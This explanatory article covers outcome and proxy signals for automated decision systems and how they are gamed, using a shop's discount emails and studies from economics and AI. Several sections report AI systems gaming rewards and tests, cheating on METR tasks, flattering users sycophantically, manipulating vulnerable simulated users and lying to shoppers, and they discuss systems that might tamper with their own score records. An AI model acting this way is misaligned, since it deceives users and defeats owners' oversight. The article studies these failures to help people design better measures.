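# Outcome signals and proxy signals for automated decision systems, and how each can be gamed

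## What are outcome signals and proxy signals?

An automated decision system is software that chooses actions (whom to lend to, what to show, what to write) without a person approving each one. Its owners improve it by scoring its choices. An outcome signal is a score based on the real-world result the owners wanted from the decision, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a customer staying. A proxy signal is a score based on something easier or quicker to measure that they expect to go with that result, such as a click or a passed test.

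People used proxies long before there was software to evaluate. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on the harm that proxies can do, lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Neth also accepts that there are practical reasons to use proxies, since someone has to decide now and the thing they care about may be too complicated to measure. A lender can't wait thirty years for every mortgage to run its course before it changes how it lends.

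### The discount message

An online shop wants to earn more from its existing customers over the coming year. Its system writes short discount emails and picks which customers get one. A reviewer reads a sample of the drafts before they go out. Customers then open the email or ignore it, some click through to the shop, and some of those buy. A year later, the accounts show what the shop earned from them. Any of these events can supply a score.

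| Signal | What the shop has on record | Who controls the measurement | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves the message | A yes or no on a draft | The reviewer, who sees only the draft | Before sending |
| Customer opens it | A request for an image hidden in the email | The customer's mail program | Minutes to days after sending |
| Customer clicks | A request for the linked page | The customer, or any software that follows links | Minutes to days after sending |
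| Customer buys within a week | An order and a payment | The customer, who has to part with money, and the shop's order system | After a week |
| Shop earns a profit over the year | A figure in the accounts, after returns, discounts and other costs | The shop's accountants | After a year |

Profit over the year is the outcome signal here, and the other four rows are proxies for it. The reviewer's approval is also an intermediate check, a proxy signal that comes from inspecting the work before anyone knows its result. Test suites for code and grading rubrics for essays are intermediate checks too. The signals get slower and closer to what the shop wants as you go down the table, and the last row gives one score per customer per year.

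Boston Globe Media, the newspaper publisher, wanted to know which subscribers to offer a discount, and which discount, to keep them and earn the most from them in the long run. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes how researchers learned a policy for this, meaning a rule that maps a subscriber's characteristics to an offer. They predicted each subscriber's long-term result from revenue and reading over the six months after the offer, and used that prediction as their score. They compared this policy with policies optimised directly on short-term proxies, and with policies optimised on the long-term results that eventually came in, which they treated as the truth.

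### Training a system and choosing between versions

Owners use a score to train a system and to choose between versions of it. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that choices that scored well become more frequent. To choose between versions, owners compare the scores of two finished systems without changing their settings. They usually do this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares the results. The shop sends messages from version A to a randomly chosen half of its customers and messages from version B to the other half. Because the customers were assigned at random, a difference between the two halves that is too large to be explained by chance comes from the versions.

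Machine learning does both within a single project. Ought, a research organisation, notes that gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights to lower its error on the training data, while architecture search looks for the network design with the lowest error on data held back from training.

Training usually puts far more pressure on a measure than an A/B test does, because it may make millions of small adjustments towards a higher score, while an A/B test chooses once between two versions. Optimisation can spoil a measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) hold in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the importance of this problem depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy. Choosing between versions is still risky, because a shop that runs two A/B tests a week for a year and always keeps the version with more clicks has selected for clicks about a hundred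 times. If it also trained the versions on clicks, it has no second measure to check for mistakes.

### An outcome is also a record

An outcome signal is only a record of a result. When a customer turns out to be worth more, for example, the system receives a number from a database. Devices, programs and people all help put that number there, and the process can fail at any step.

Email opens are a well-documented example of a proxy signal. According to *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events*, a guide from Twilio SendGrid, a company that sends email for businesses, senders embed an invisible image in each message. The sender logs an open when the recipient's mail program loads the image, without observing whether anyone reads the message. Since iOS 15, Apple's mail program has offered a privacy feature that downloads such content in the background "regardless of whether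 you engage with the email", according to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*. As a result, messages that nobody opened are logged as opened. When the recipient does read the message in Apple Mail, the image loads from Apple's stored copy, so the sender receives no further request and can't log the actual open. Twilio SendGrid flags opens that it suspects come from Apple's feature, but it can also flag real opens by people who use the feature.

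The guide is too confident in recommending clicks as a strong measure of engagement on the ground that a click is intentional. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body, looked at send, open and click data from large and small email providers. Its *Exploring the Growing Impact of Nonhuman Interactions (NHI) on Email Send Metrics* explains that security software follows the links in a message to check where they lead, and each visit registers as a click. In its guidance for marketing and sales staff, M3AAWG (2020) reported that the effect of such software on email figures had grown steadily for several years.

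Purchases and profits are records too. An order stays in the week's count even if the customer returns the goods in week two. A year's profit depends on which costs the accountants charge to the discount programme, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the customer would have bought at full price anyway. These records serve the shop's purpose better than the log of opens, probably much better, but the difference is one of degree.

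"Outcome" and "proxy" are therefore positions on a scale, and two questions place a signal on it.

The difference between a proxy signal and an outcome signal is a matter of degree, and depends on how much can still happen between the signal and what the owners want. After opening a shop's email, a customer can still lose interest, click and not buy, or buy now what they would have bought next month without a discount. After a year's profit, very little can intervene, unless the shop also cares about year three. In the *Boston Globe* study, six months of revenue was a proxy for something later, but a shop that had been relying on clicks would have called the same figure an outcome. The literature also uses the terms loosely. Ought distinguishes between scoring a system's results and scoring the way it works, and classes a search engine trained on user ratings under outcomes, although a user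 can rate a document long before learning whether it helped.

How easily a signal can be gamed depends partly on whether the system being scored can influence the measurement. The reviewer judges text that the system writes, so the system can win approval by changing the wording without improving the offer. It has no such influence over the bank's payment records. But if it has permission to edit the order database, for example to process refunds, it can also change the year's profit figure. Ought expects this to matter more as systems improve, because systems optimised for a score will eventually compromise the sensor if that is easier than doing the work. This forecast rests on an argument, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. The shop can already check whether its system can write to the order database.

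How close a signal is to the goal doesn't determine how easily the system can forge it. An email open is far from profit, yet a system that only writes emails cannot log an open by itself. Profit recorded in a ledger is very close to the goal, but it is easy to forge if the system can edit the ledger. The label "outcome" usually indicates how close a signal is to the goal, but not whether the system can alter it.

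### Three failures that share a name

The Reserve Bank of Australia traces Goodhart's law to a paper on British monetary management by the economist Charles Goodhart, in the volumes from the bank's Sydney conference of July 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the law as any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* credits the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart has called the original "a throwaway line in a speech".

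People now cite Goodhart's law for almost any disappointment with a metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that this broad use has made its meaning unclear. A metric can fail in at least three ways, which require different fixes.

The proxy may never have matched the goal. Purchases within a week leave out returns and the cost of the discount, so a message can do well on purchases and lose money from the first day, even if nobody is trying to raise the measure. Neth describes several ways this can happen. A proxy can cover only some of the features that matter, as weekly purchases do. It can cover all of them with the wrong weights, as when a shop adds sales and customer satisfaction one for one because it doesn't know how to weight them. Or it can measure something else that people believe is correlated with the goal, as clicks do. Old data can often reveal a mismatch, for example when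 the shop compares last year's clicks with last year's profit. Strictly speaking, such a mismatch isn't Goodhart's law, since Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the name "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation itself breaks the relationship between proxy and goal.

The system may game the score, which means raising it without bringing about what its designers wanted it to track. Suppose the shop trains its system on opens. Messages headed "A problem with your order" get more opens than honest ones, so training makes them more frequent until the system writes little else. This can happen without anyone planning it or the system intending it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained AI system scores highly in this way without doing the intended task. Measurement tampering is a cruder method that changes the record but not what the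 record describes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the grades useless for measuring what they have learned. Old data give little warning of either problem, because nobody wrote alarming subject lines or altered records until the score had consequences.

The people the system makes decisions about may also game it. Regular customers notice that the shop sends discounts to anyone who abandons a full basket, so they start abandoning full baskets. The system keeps applying the rule it learned, even though its inputs no longer mean what they used to. Hennessy and Goodhart model this for prediction formulas such as credit scores. A statistician fits a formula to honest data about past people and publishes it. Each later person can then shift the variables in their own file, at a cost, and picks the shift that maximises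 predicted score minus cost. If the formula gives a variable the weight $\beta$, and shifting it by an amount $a$ costs $\frac{c}{2}a^2$, the best shift is $\beta/c$ and the prediction rises by $\beta^2/c$. With $\beta = 2$ and $c = 4$, everyone shifts the variable by half a unit and raises their predicted score by one point. People manipulate variables with large weights the most, and those are the variables the formula relies on most.

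In this model, everyone shifts by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract that amount from every prediction and recover the accuracy of honest data. People still put effort into manipulation, even though it gains them nothing, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. This assumes that the statistician knows how much effort manipulation takes and that it takes everyone the same amount. A shop seldom knows how much effort it takes a customer to abandon a basket.

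These failures can look identical to the shop's owner if opens climb by a third while profit stays flat. More customers may have switched to Apple's mail program, so that Apple's servers fetch the images. The system may have found the alarming subject lines. Or customers may have worked out that people who open every message get better discounts. Leaving out the flagged opens would show roughly how much of the rise comes from Apple's servers, and reading a hundred of the messages would reveal the subject lines. Neither check would identify customers who open messages to get discounts, because their opens are real and look like interest. To detect that behavior, the shop would have to stop tying discounts to opens for a random group of customers and watch whether that group opens fewer messages over some months.

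## Why do proxy signals fail once a system optimises them?

A proxy can do serious harm even when nobody games it. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of predicted cost.

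The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

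A more accurate version of the software wouldn't have helped, because accurate predictions of cost reproduce the gap in spending. Review by doctors didn't help much either. They could consider anyone above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic illnesses in each band had been chosen.

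Changing what the software predicted reduced the racial disparity in its scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the software predicted an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

No patient or program had been trying to raise this score. Optimising a system for a proxy score can make the proxy fail in further ways.

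### Effort moves to whatever the score counts

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained the mechanism for human employees. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them, and paying for those draws the worker's effort towards them and away from everything else. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would give up promoting curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. A factory worker on piece rates may turn out more units of worse quality, or wear out the machines. Some people cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

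Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally gives the wrong incentives, even to a worker who doesn't mind risk. Standard theory had explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of risk. Because Baker's result doesn't depend on that dislike, it is relevant to software, which has no income to protect.

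Suppose the online shop's system can put effort $a_1$ into describing offers accurately and effort $a_2$ into writing alarming subject lines. Each unit of $a_1$ adds 1 to both the shop's value and the score. Each unit of $a_2$ adds 2 to the score but subtracts 1 from the shop's value, because customers stop trusting the shop. Effort carries a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, so each further unit of either kind adds more to the penalty than the last. In a trained system, this penalty represents how hard it is for training to find and strengthen a behaviour.

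$$\text{value} = a_1 - a_2 \qquad \text{score} = a_1 + 2a_2 \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_1^2 + a_2^2\right)$$

A system rewarded one for one on the score maximises score minus cost. Setting the derivative for each kind of effort to zero gives $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, so the score is 5 and the value is −1. If the shop had ruled out alarming subject lines ($a_2 = 0$), the system would have picked $a_1 = 1$, and score and value would both have been 1. An owner who looked only at the score would rate the first system five times better than the second, even though its value is lower.

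The shop loses money with any positive reward, however weak. If the system earns $b$ for each point of score, it picks $a_1 = b$ and $a_2 = 2b$, and the value is $-b$, so the best reward is none at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion in a more general model, where a fixed wage can be best even though the employer has good measures of part of the work. Prendergast (1999) reports the resulting prediction that employers will rarely tie pay to explicit measures in complex jobs where workers have a lot of room to shift their effort.

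A proxy that works for a while is more dangerous. Suppose alarming subject lines lose the shop only a quarter of a point per unit, and that $a_1$ can't go above 1 because the shop can say only so much about a discount truthfully.

| Reward per point of score ($b$) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 13 | −0.5 |

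Score and value rise together at first. Once the useful effort runs out, all further improvement in the score comes from the harmful kind. A shop that checked the relationship early, at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, would have found a perfect correlation and drawn the wrong lesson from it. (Medical statisticians worry about a related reversal, the surrogate paradox, in which a measurement goes with good health across patients and yet a treatment that improves it does harm.)

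An early demonstration of this curve came from language models. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models, which predict how a judge would rate an answer, on ratings from a larger model that stood in for human judges. As they optimised answers against the small models, the larger model's ratings rose and then fell, while the small models' ratings kept rising. The systems are old now, but the study gave researchers a way to measure and plot over-optimisation.

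### The best score is partly luck

Scores can also disappoint when the system has no way to influence them. Suppose the shop tries many subject lines, and each line's score is its true value plus independent noise. Both follow a bell curve around zero, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. The true value to expect from a line that scored $s$ is

$$E[\text{value} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2}\, s$$

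If true value and noise have equal variances, the expected true value of a line that scores $s$ is $s/2$, so on average half of a high score is noise. If the shop tests a hundred lines and keeps the top scorer, that line will have a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, both measured in standard deviations of true value. A shop that could see the true values would have found a line worth about 2.5.

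This selection effect makes the shop too optimistic, but the winner is still well above the average line. The loss is larger when the noise includes rare, huge errors. If a fault occasionally multiplies a message's recorded opens by a thousand, the top scorer will nearly always be a message affected by the fault, and its true value will be about average.

Retesting the winning subject line on new customers shows whether it won through luck or distortion. A line that won by luck falls back towards its true open rate because the random noise is different in the second test, whereas an alarming line does just as well again because customers do open the email. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure, and an employer may have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

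### Is any proxy completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that can never mislead. They compare the policies that a system could follow. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward a policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_2(\pi)$ for its proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

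$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, moving from one available policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of proxy and true values is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The proxy still omits the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts, so a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the owner.

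The proxy is safe only if the robot doesn't randomise its choices. For example, one robot might always clean the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 compared with 0.9, even though the owner gets a value of only 1 from it and 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may use any randomised policy, two rewards can be unhackable (meaning that no change of policy raises one while lowering the other) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is linear in how often each action occurs in each situation, so small shifts in probability can exploit any difference between the two rankings. Restricting the system to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because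 that set still has room for small shifts in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues showed, however, that if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is some proxy that differs from the true reward, isn't constant and can't be hacked. Their original condition was slightly too loose because it allowed cases such as a list of only two policies, where any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with a correction that excludes such cases. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a proxy someone has already chosen is safe.

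Proxies can still be useful despite the impossibility result, because its definition of hackability is very broad. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if they rank even two policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find those policies. The definition also covers harmless cases, where a policy scores badly on the proxy but does enormous good. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change and receive a lower proxy score. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

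*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what an owner needs to know. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the shop's base policy is to send nothing, which has a value of 0, the system in the table above isn't reward hacking until $b$ exceeds 2.

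Optimising the same proxy can help or harm, depending on the starting point. Neth gives an example with two goods, $x$ and $y$, which matter equally. Resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, neither can go below zero, and the proxy counts only $x$. Maximising the proxy pushes $y$ to zero and $x$ to about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each sees their total fall from 6 to about 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each sees it rise slightly from 4. Neglecting $y$ does limited damage because $y$ cannot fall below zero.

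### Approval, rubrics and tests as signals

How often optimisation finds the bad policies has to be tested by experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Broader counts are hard to trust. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analyses 15,247 training episodes and reports that hacking is less frequent when the reward is better aligned with the true objective. Experts labelled only 2,156 of those episodes, and the study's own detectors labelled the rest. One detector flags episodes in which reward and true objective stop correlating, so the method itself partly produces the finding in the larger set, as the researchers acknowledge.

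There is better evidence about user approval, an obvious proxy for a chatbot because it arrives within seconds. In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained language models on immediate feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who could be won over that way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. A random sample of a hundred conversations would include, on average, only two with vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated by language models, the study shows that training can find this strategy, but not how often real users would reward it.

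In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, the failure can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, where users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The A/B tests also measured short-term approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much.

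Rubrics can create a similar problem in technical work. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on ten data-science tasks, such as predicting which customers a bank will lose. Each model worked as an agent, writing and running code over several steps. The test environment computed a process reward, weighted 55% on predictive performance, 30% on the quality of the code and working method, and 15% on the plan. At the end, it scored the agent's program once on hidden data, on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference solution. Runs with no valid result scored 0.

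Agents using the researchers' preferred workflow scored 0.754 on the hidden data. The researchers then told agents to maximise the process reward. The reward rose by only 0.003 when the instruction didn't name its criteria and by 0.014 when it did, while hidden-test quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039 respectively. The agents largely failed to game the reward, and their work still got worse.

The experiment probably understates the danger, because the agents only read an instruction and were not trained on the reward for thousands of rounds. The researchers had also made the reward hard to game by hiding the detailed checks and giving zero for serious violations such as using the target data as an input. In 120 runs where they told agents to treat the reward as the only goal and deliberately not solve the task, quality was 0.083 lower and reward 0.027 lower than in matched ordinary runs. None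 of the agents tampered with the protected data or accessed the private labels. In 10 of the 40 combinations in the wider set of four models and ten tasks, however, the agents gained some reward that the checks failed to catch.

Tests that only compare finished models can be gamed too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. Anyone who trained or chose a model by counting those runs as successes would have been selecting partly for cheating.

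### When do proxies do well?

Light optimisation pressure is one condition that favours proxies. The agents in *GRACE-DS* that scored 0.754 also corrected their programs using proxy feedback as they worked: error messages, vague hints about unfinished steps and a validation score. Agents with a single attempt scored 0.536, and agents that could start afresh several times, with at least as many model calls, scored 0.686. Within a task, the process reward also correlated positively with hidden-test quality on nine tasks out of ten, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3. When Tsymbalov and colleagues pooled all the tasks, the correlation turned slightly negative. A proxy like that can help an agent fix its program and still be useless for ranking agents that did different tasks.

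A proxy is also safer when the system has few actions available. If a shop's system picks among five subject lines written by staff, none of them alarming, the shop can score it on opens with little risk. The same score is dangerous for a system that writes its own subject lines, because it could write alarming ones to get more opens. In theory, too, harmless proxies are possible when there are few policies to choose from, but practically impossible once a system can vary its behaviour freely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or optimising something other than reward.

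A proxy's most valuable property is a tight causal link to the outcome, so that the only practical way to raise the score is to do what the owner wants. Correlation in old data doesn't guarantee such a link, as the example of health-care costs showed. Owners can sometimes create the link themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that piece rates do less harm if the employer can check quality separately, or can have one worker produce the goods and another care for the machines. They also find that employers should restrict a worker's other activities most severely where the work itself is hardest to measure. The shop should therefore give a system scored on opens much less freedom over what it sends than a system scored on payments.

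## Why might real-world outcomes be harder to game?

The usual argument for scoring a system on real outcomes makes four claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

An outcome signal is closer to the goal than a proxy signal is. An alarming subject line raises the online shop's clicks even if customers later ask for refunds or stop buying, but those refunds and lost customers reduce the year's profit.

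Faking an outcome is usually harder than faking a proxy, because it requires events to turn out a certain way or other people to go along. A short script can click a link ten thousand times, but faking ten thousand orders takes ten thousand payments, and faking a year's profit takes someone willing to keep paying for a year.

The people involved in an outcome also have their own reasons to notice when something is wrong. A customer who never got a promised discount asks for the money back, and an auditor is responsible for the accounts. By contrast, a reviewer who approves a draft offer loses nothing if the offer turns out to be bad.

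Trying to raise an outcome may lead a system to make real improvements. If it searches for whatever makes customers buy again, some of what it finds will be better offers. A system that searches for ways to get a reviewer's approval may find better offers too, but it will also find phrases that reviewers like.

Some signals are only partly protected in this way. A star rating comes from a customer with a reason to complain, yet sellers can buy false ratings cheaply. A school exam has little in common with the rest of a pupil's life, but studying for it still helps most pupils.

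### When does faking pay?

Gaming pays when faking a unit of the signal costs less than earning it. Suppose the shop pays an advertising agency $10 for each order from a new customer. Winning a real customer costs the agency $6. It can also order goods itself and send them back later, which costs $1 a time. Write $k$ for the cost of earning an order, $f$ for the direct cost of faking one, $q$ for the chance that the shop catches the fake, and $L$ for what the agency then loses. Faking is the better deal when

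$$f + qL < k$$

Waiting makes the signal safer only because more of the fake orders have been returned by then. If the shop pays after a week, when 30% of the fake orders have come back, each fake costs the agency $1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ dollars, and the agency does better by faking. If the shop waits two months, when 80% have come back, each fake costs 9 dollars, and the agency does better by advertising.

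In practice, earning orders and faking them both get harder the more the agency does of them. Suppose earning $a$ orders costs $\frac{1}{2}c_e a^2$ and faking $a$ orders costs $\frac{1}{2}c_f a^2$. An agency paid $b$ per order then earns $b/c_e$ orders and fakes $b/c_f$, or $c_e/c_f$ fakes for each genuine order. Raising the cost of faking therefore reduces gaming but doesn't end it. If faking is ten times as costly as earning, the agency still fakes one order for every ten it earns.

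For a trained system, faking is again as hard as finding the trick in training, and detection matters only if it lowers the score or leads the owner to change the system. For example, a refund automatically lowers the shop's profit, but an angry phone call doesn't affect the score unless the shop includes complaints in it.

### Improving and gaming

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better decision. Researchers in this field call it improvement when someone changes a feature that causes the outcome, and gaming when the feature is only correlated with it. A borrower who pays off an old debt has more money left each month for the new loan. A borrower who makes extra phone calls because the lender's formula favours frequent callers is no more likely to repay.

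In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled people who choose where to put their effort, and worked out when an evaluator can get them to improve instead of gaming the classifier. They showed that if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear rule can too.

Sometimes changing the weights on different measures can't discourage gaming. Suppose an hour of study raises a pupil's test mark and homework mark by one point each, and half an hour of copying answers does the same. Copying takes half the time for the same gain, however the teacher weights the two marks. The teacher has to make copying harder or measure something else.

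Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. This is hard because a lender, for example, has plenty of data on which features correlate with repayment but much less on which ones cause it.

Scoring on the outcome avoids part of this problem. A lender that scores its system on repayment can reward any change in how it treats borrowers that makes them repay, even if nobody had listed that change as a possible cause in advance. This works only if the repayment record is accurate and the lender compares similar borrowers, since a system can also raise its repayment rate by approving only the safest ones.

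### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that calculate credit scores from phone use. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app with a research centre in Nairobi, and 1,557 people took part. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid cash to people its formula classified as, for example, high earners.

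In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The size of the response showed how hard that behaviour was to change. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a person shifts a behaviour by its weight divided by the difficulty of changing it, but here the difficulty varies between people. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's prediction can't correct for it.

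The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated costs. The last column below shows the model's predicted response, which is one cent divided by each cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (US cents per action squared) | Extra actions in a week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
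| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Received calls cost more than twice as much to fake as outgoing ones, which fits the claim that faking is more expensive when it requires other people's cooperation. But this requirement offers little protection when people cooperate for free. Received texts cost hardly more to fake than sent ones, probably because friends usually reply to texts.

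In the final stage, the researchers compared two formulas. The standard one came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features. The robust one chose its intercept $\alpha$ and weights $\beta$ to minimise

$$E\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta'(x + C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is the right payment, $x$ is the person's normal behaviour and $C$ holds the costs of changing it. The term $C^{-1}\beta$ is the faking that the weights themselves provoke, and the standard method leaves it out. For income, the standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the robust one deducted only 0.107. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake, fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542.

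Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2025 manuscript of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust formula, and to seeing or not seeing how it worked. Weekly payments averaged about $3. Across income, intelligence and phone activity, the standard formula's typical error was $4.00 when it was secret and $4.93 when participants could see it. The robust formula's typical error was $3.80 when secret and $4.31 when visible. The manuscript reports that disclosure made the standard formula 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust one 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

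These comparisons come from fairly few observations. The 2020 version had 252 person-weeks under the visible standard formula and 216 under the visible robust one. Twelve phone behaviours also explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with. Björkegren and colleagues point out that the model leaves out improvement in the trait, because it assumes that none of the behaviours causes it.

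Owners can measure how hard a signal is to fake before relying on it, which is the most useful result for the argument about outcomes. They may not need a field experiment, because the 2026 appendix also gives a formula for income that uses estimates of this difficulty taken from survey questions. If everyone could see the formulas, the model predicts an error of $3.64 for the survey-based formula, compared with $3.88 for the standard formula and $3.59 for the one built from measured difficulty.

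### Judging advice by its consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn from grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as profit, exam results or a person's heart rate. They contrast these with human prejudgement, where a person rates an answer without seeing what it leads to. People can also supply grounded rewards, for instance by reporting how a cake tasted instead of how good the recipe looked.

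Their main objection to prejudgement is that it limits what a system can learn. If raters don't recognise a good idea, training will discourage it. A separate objection is that raters are easy to fool, but the same remedy may help with both.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the remedy on language models that advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the adviser could see which products met it. One version of the adviser learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown the shopper how the purchase turned out. During training, a larger language model played the shopper, the rater and the simulator.

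An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the adviser can raise those expectations by lying. But the adviser's claims don't change the resolution of the television the shopper chooses. When the adviser was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the simulated shoppers' true benefit fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

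Liang and colleagues then tested the two advisers with 200 people in an online study. They scored true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on ratings after simulated results |
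|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An owner who compared the advisers on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between them, and would have slightly favoured the one that left people worse off.

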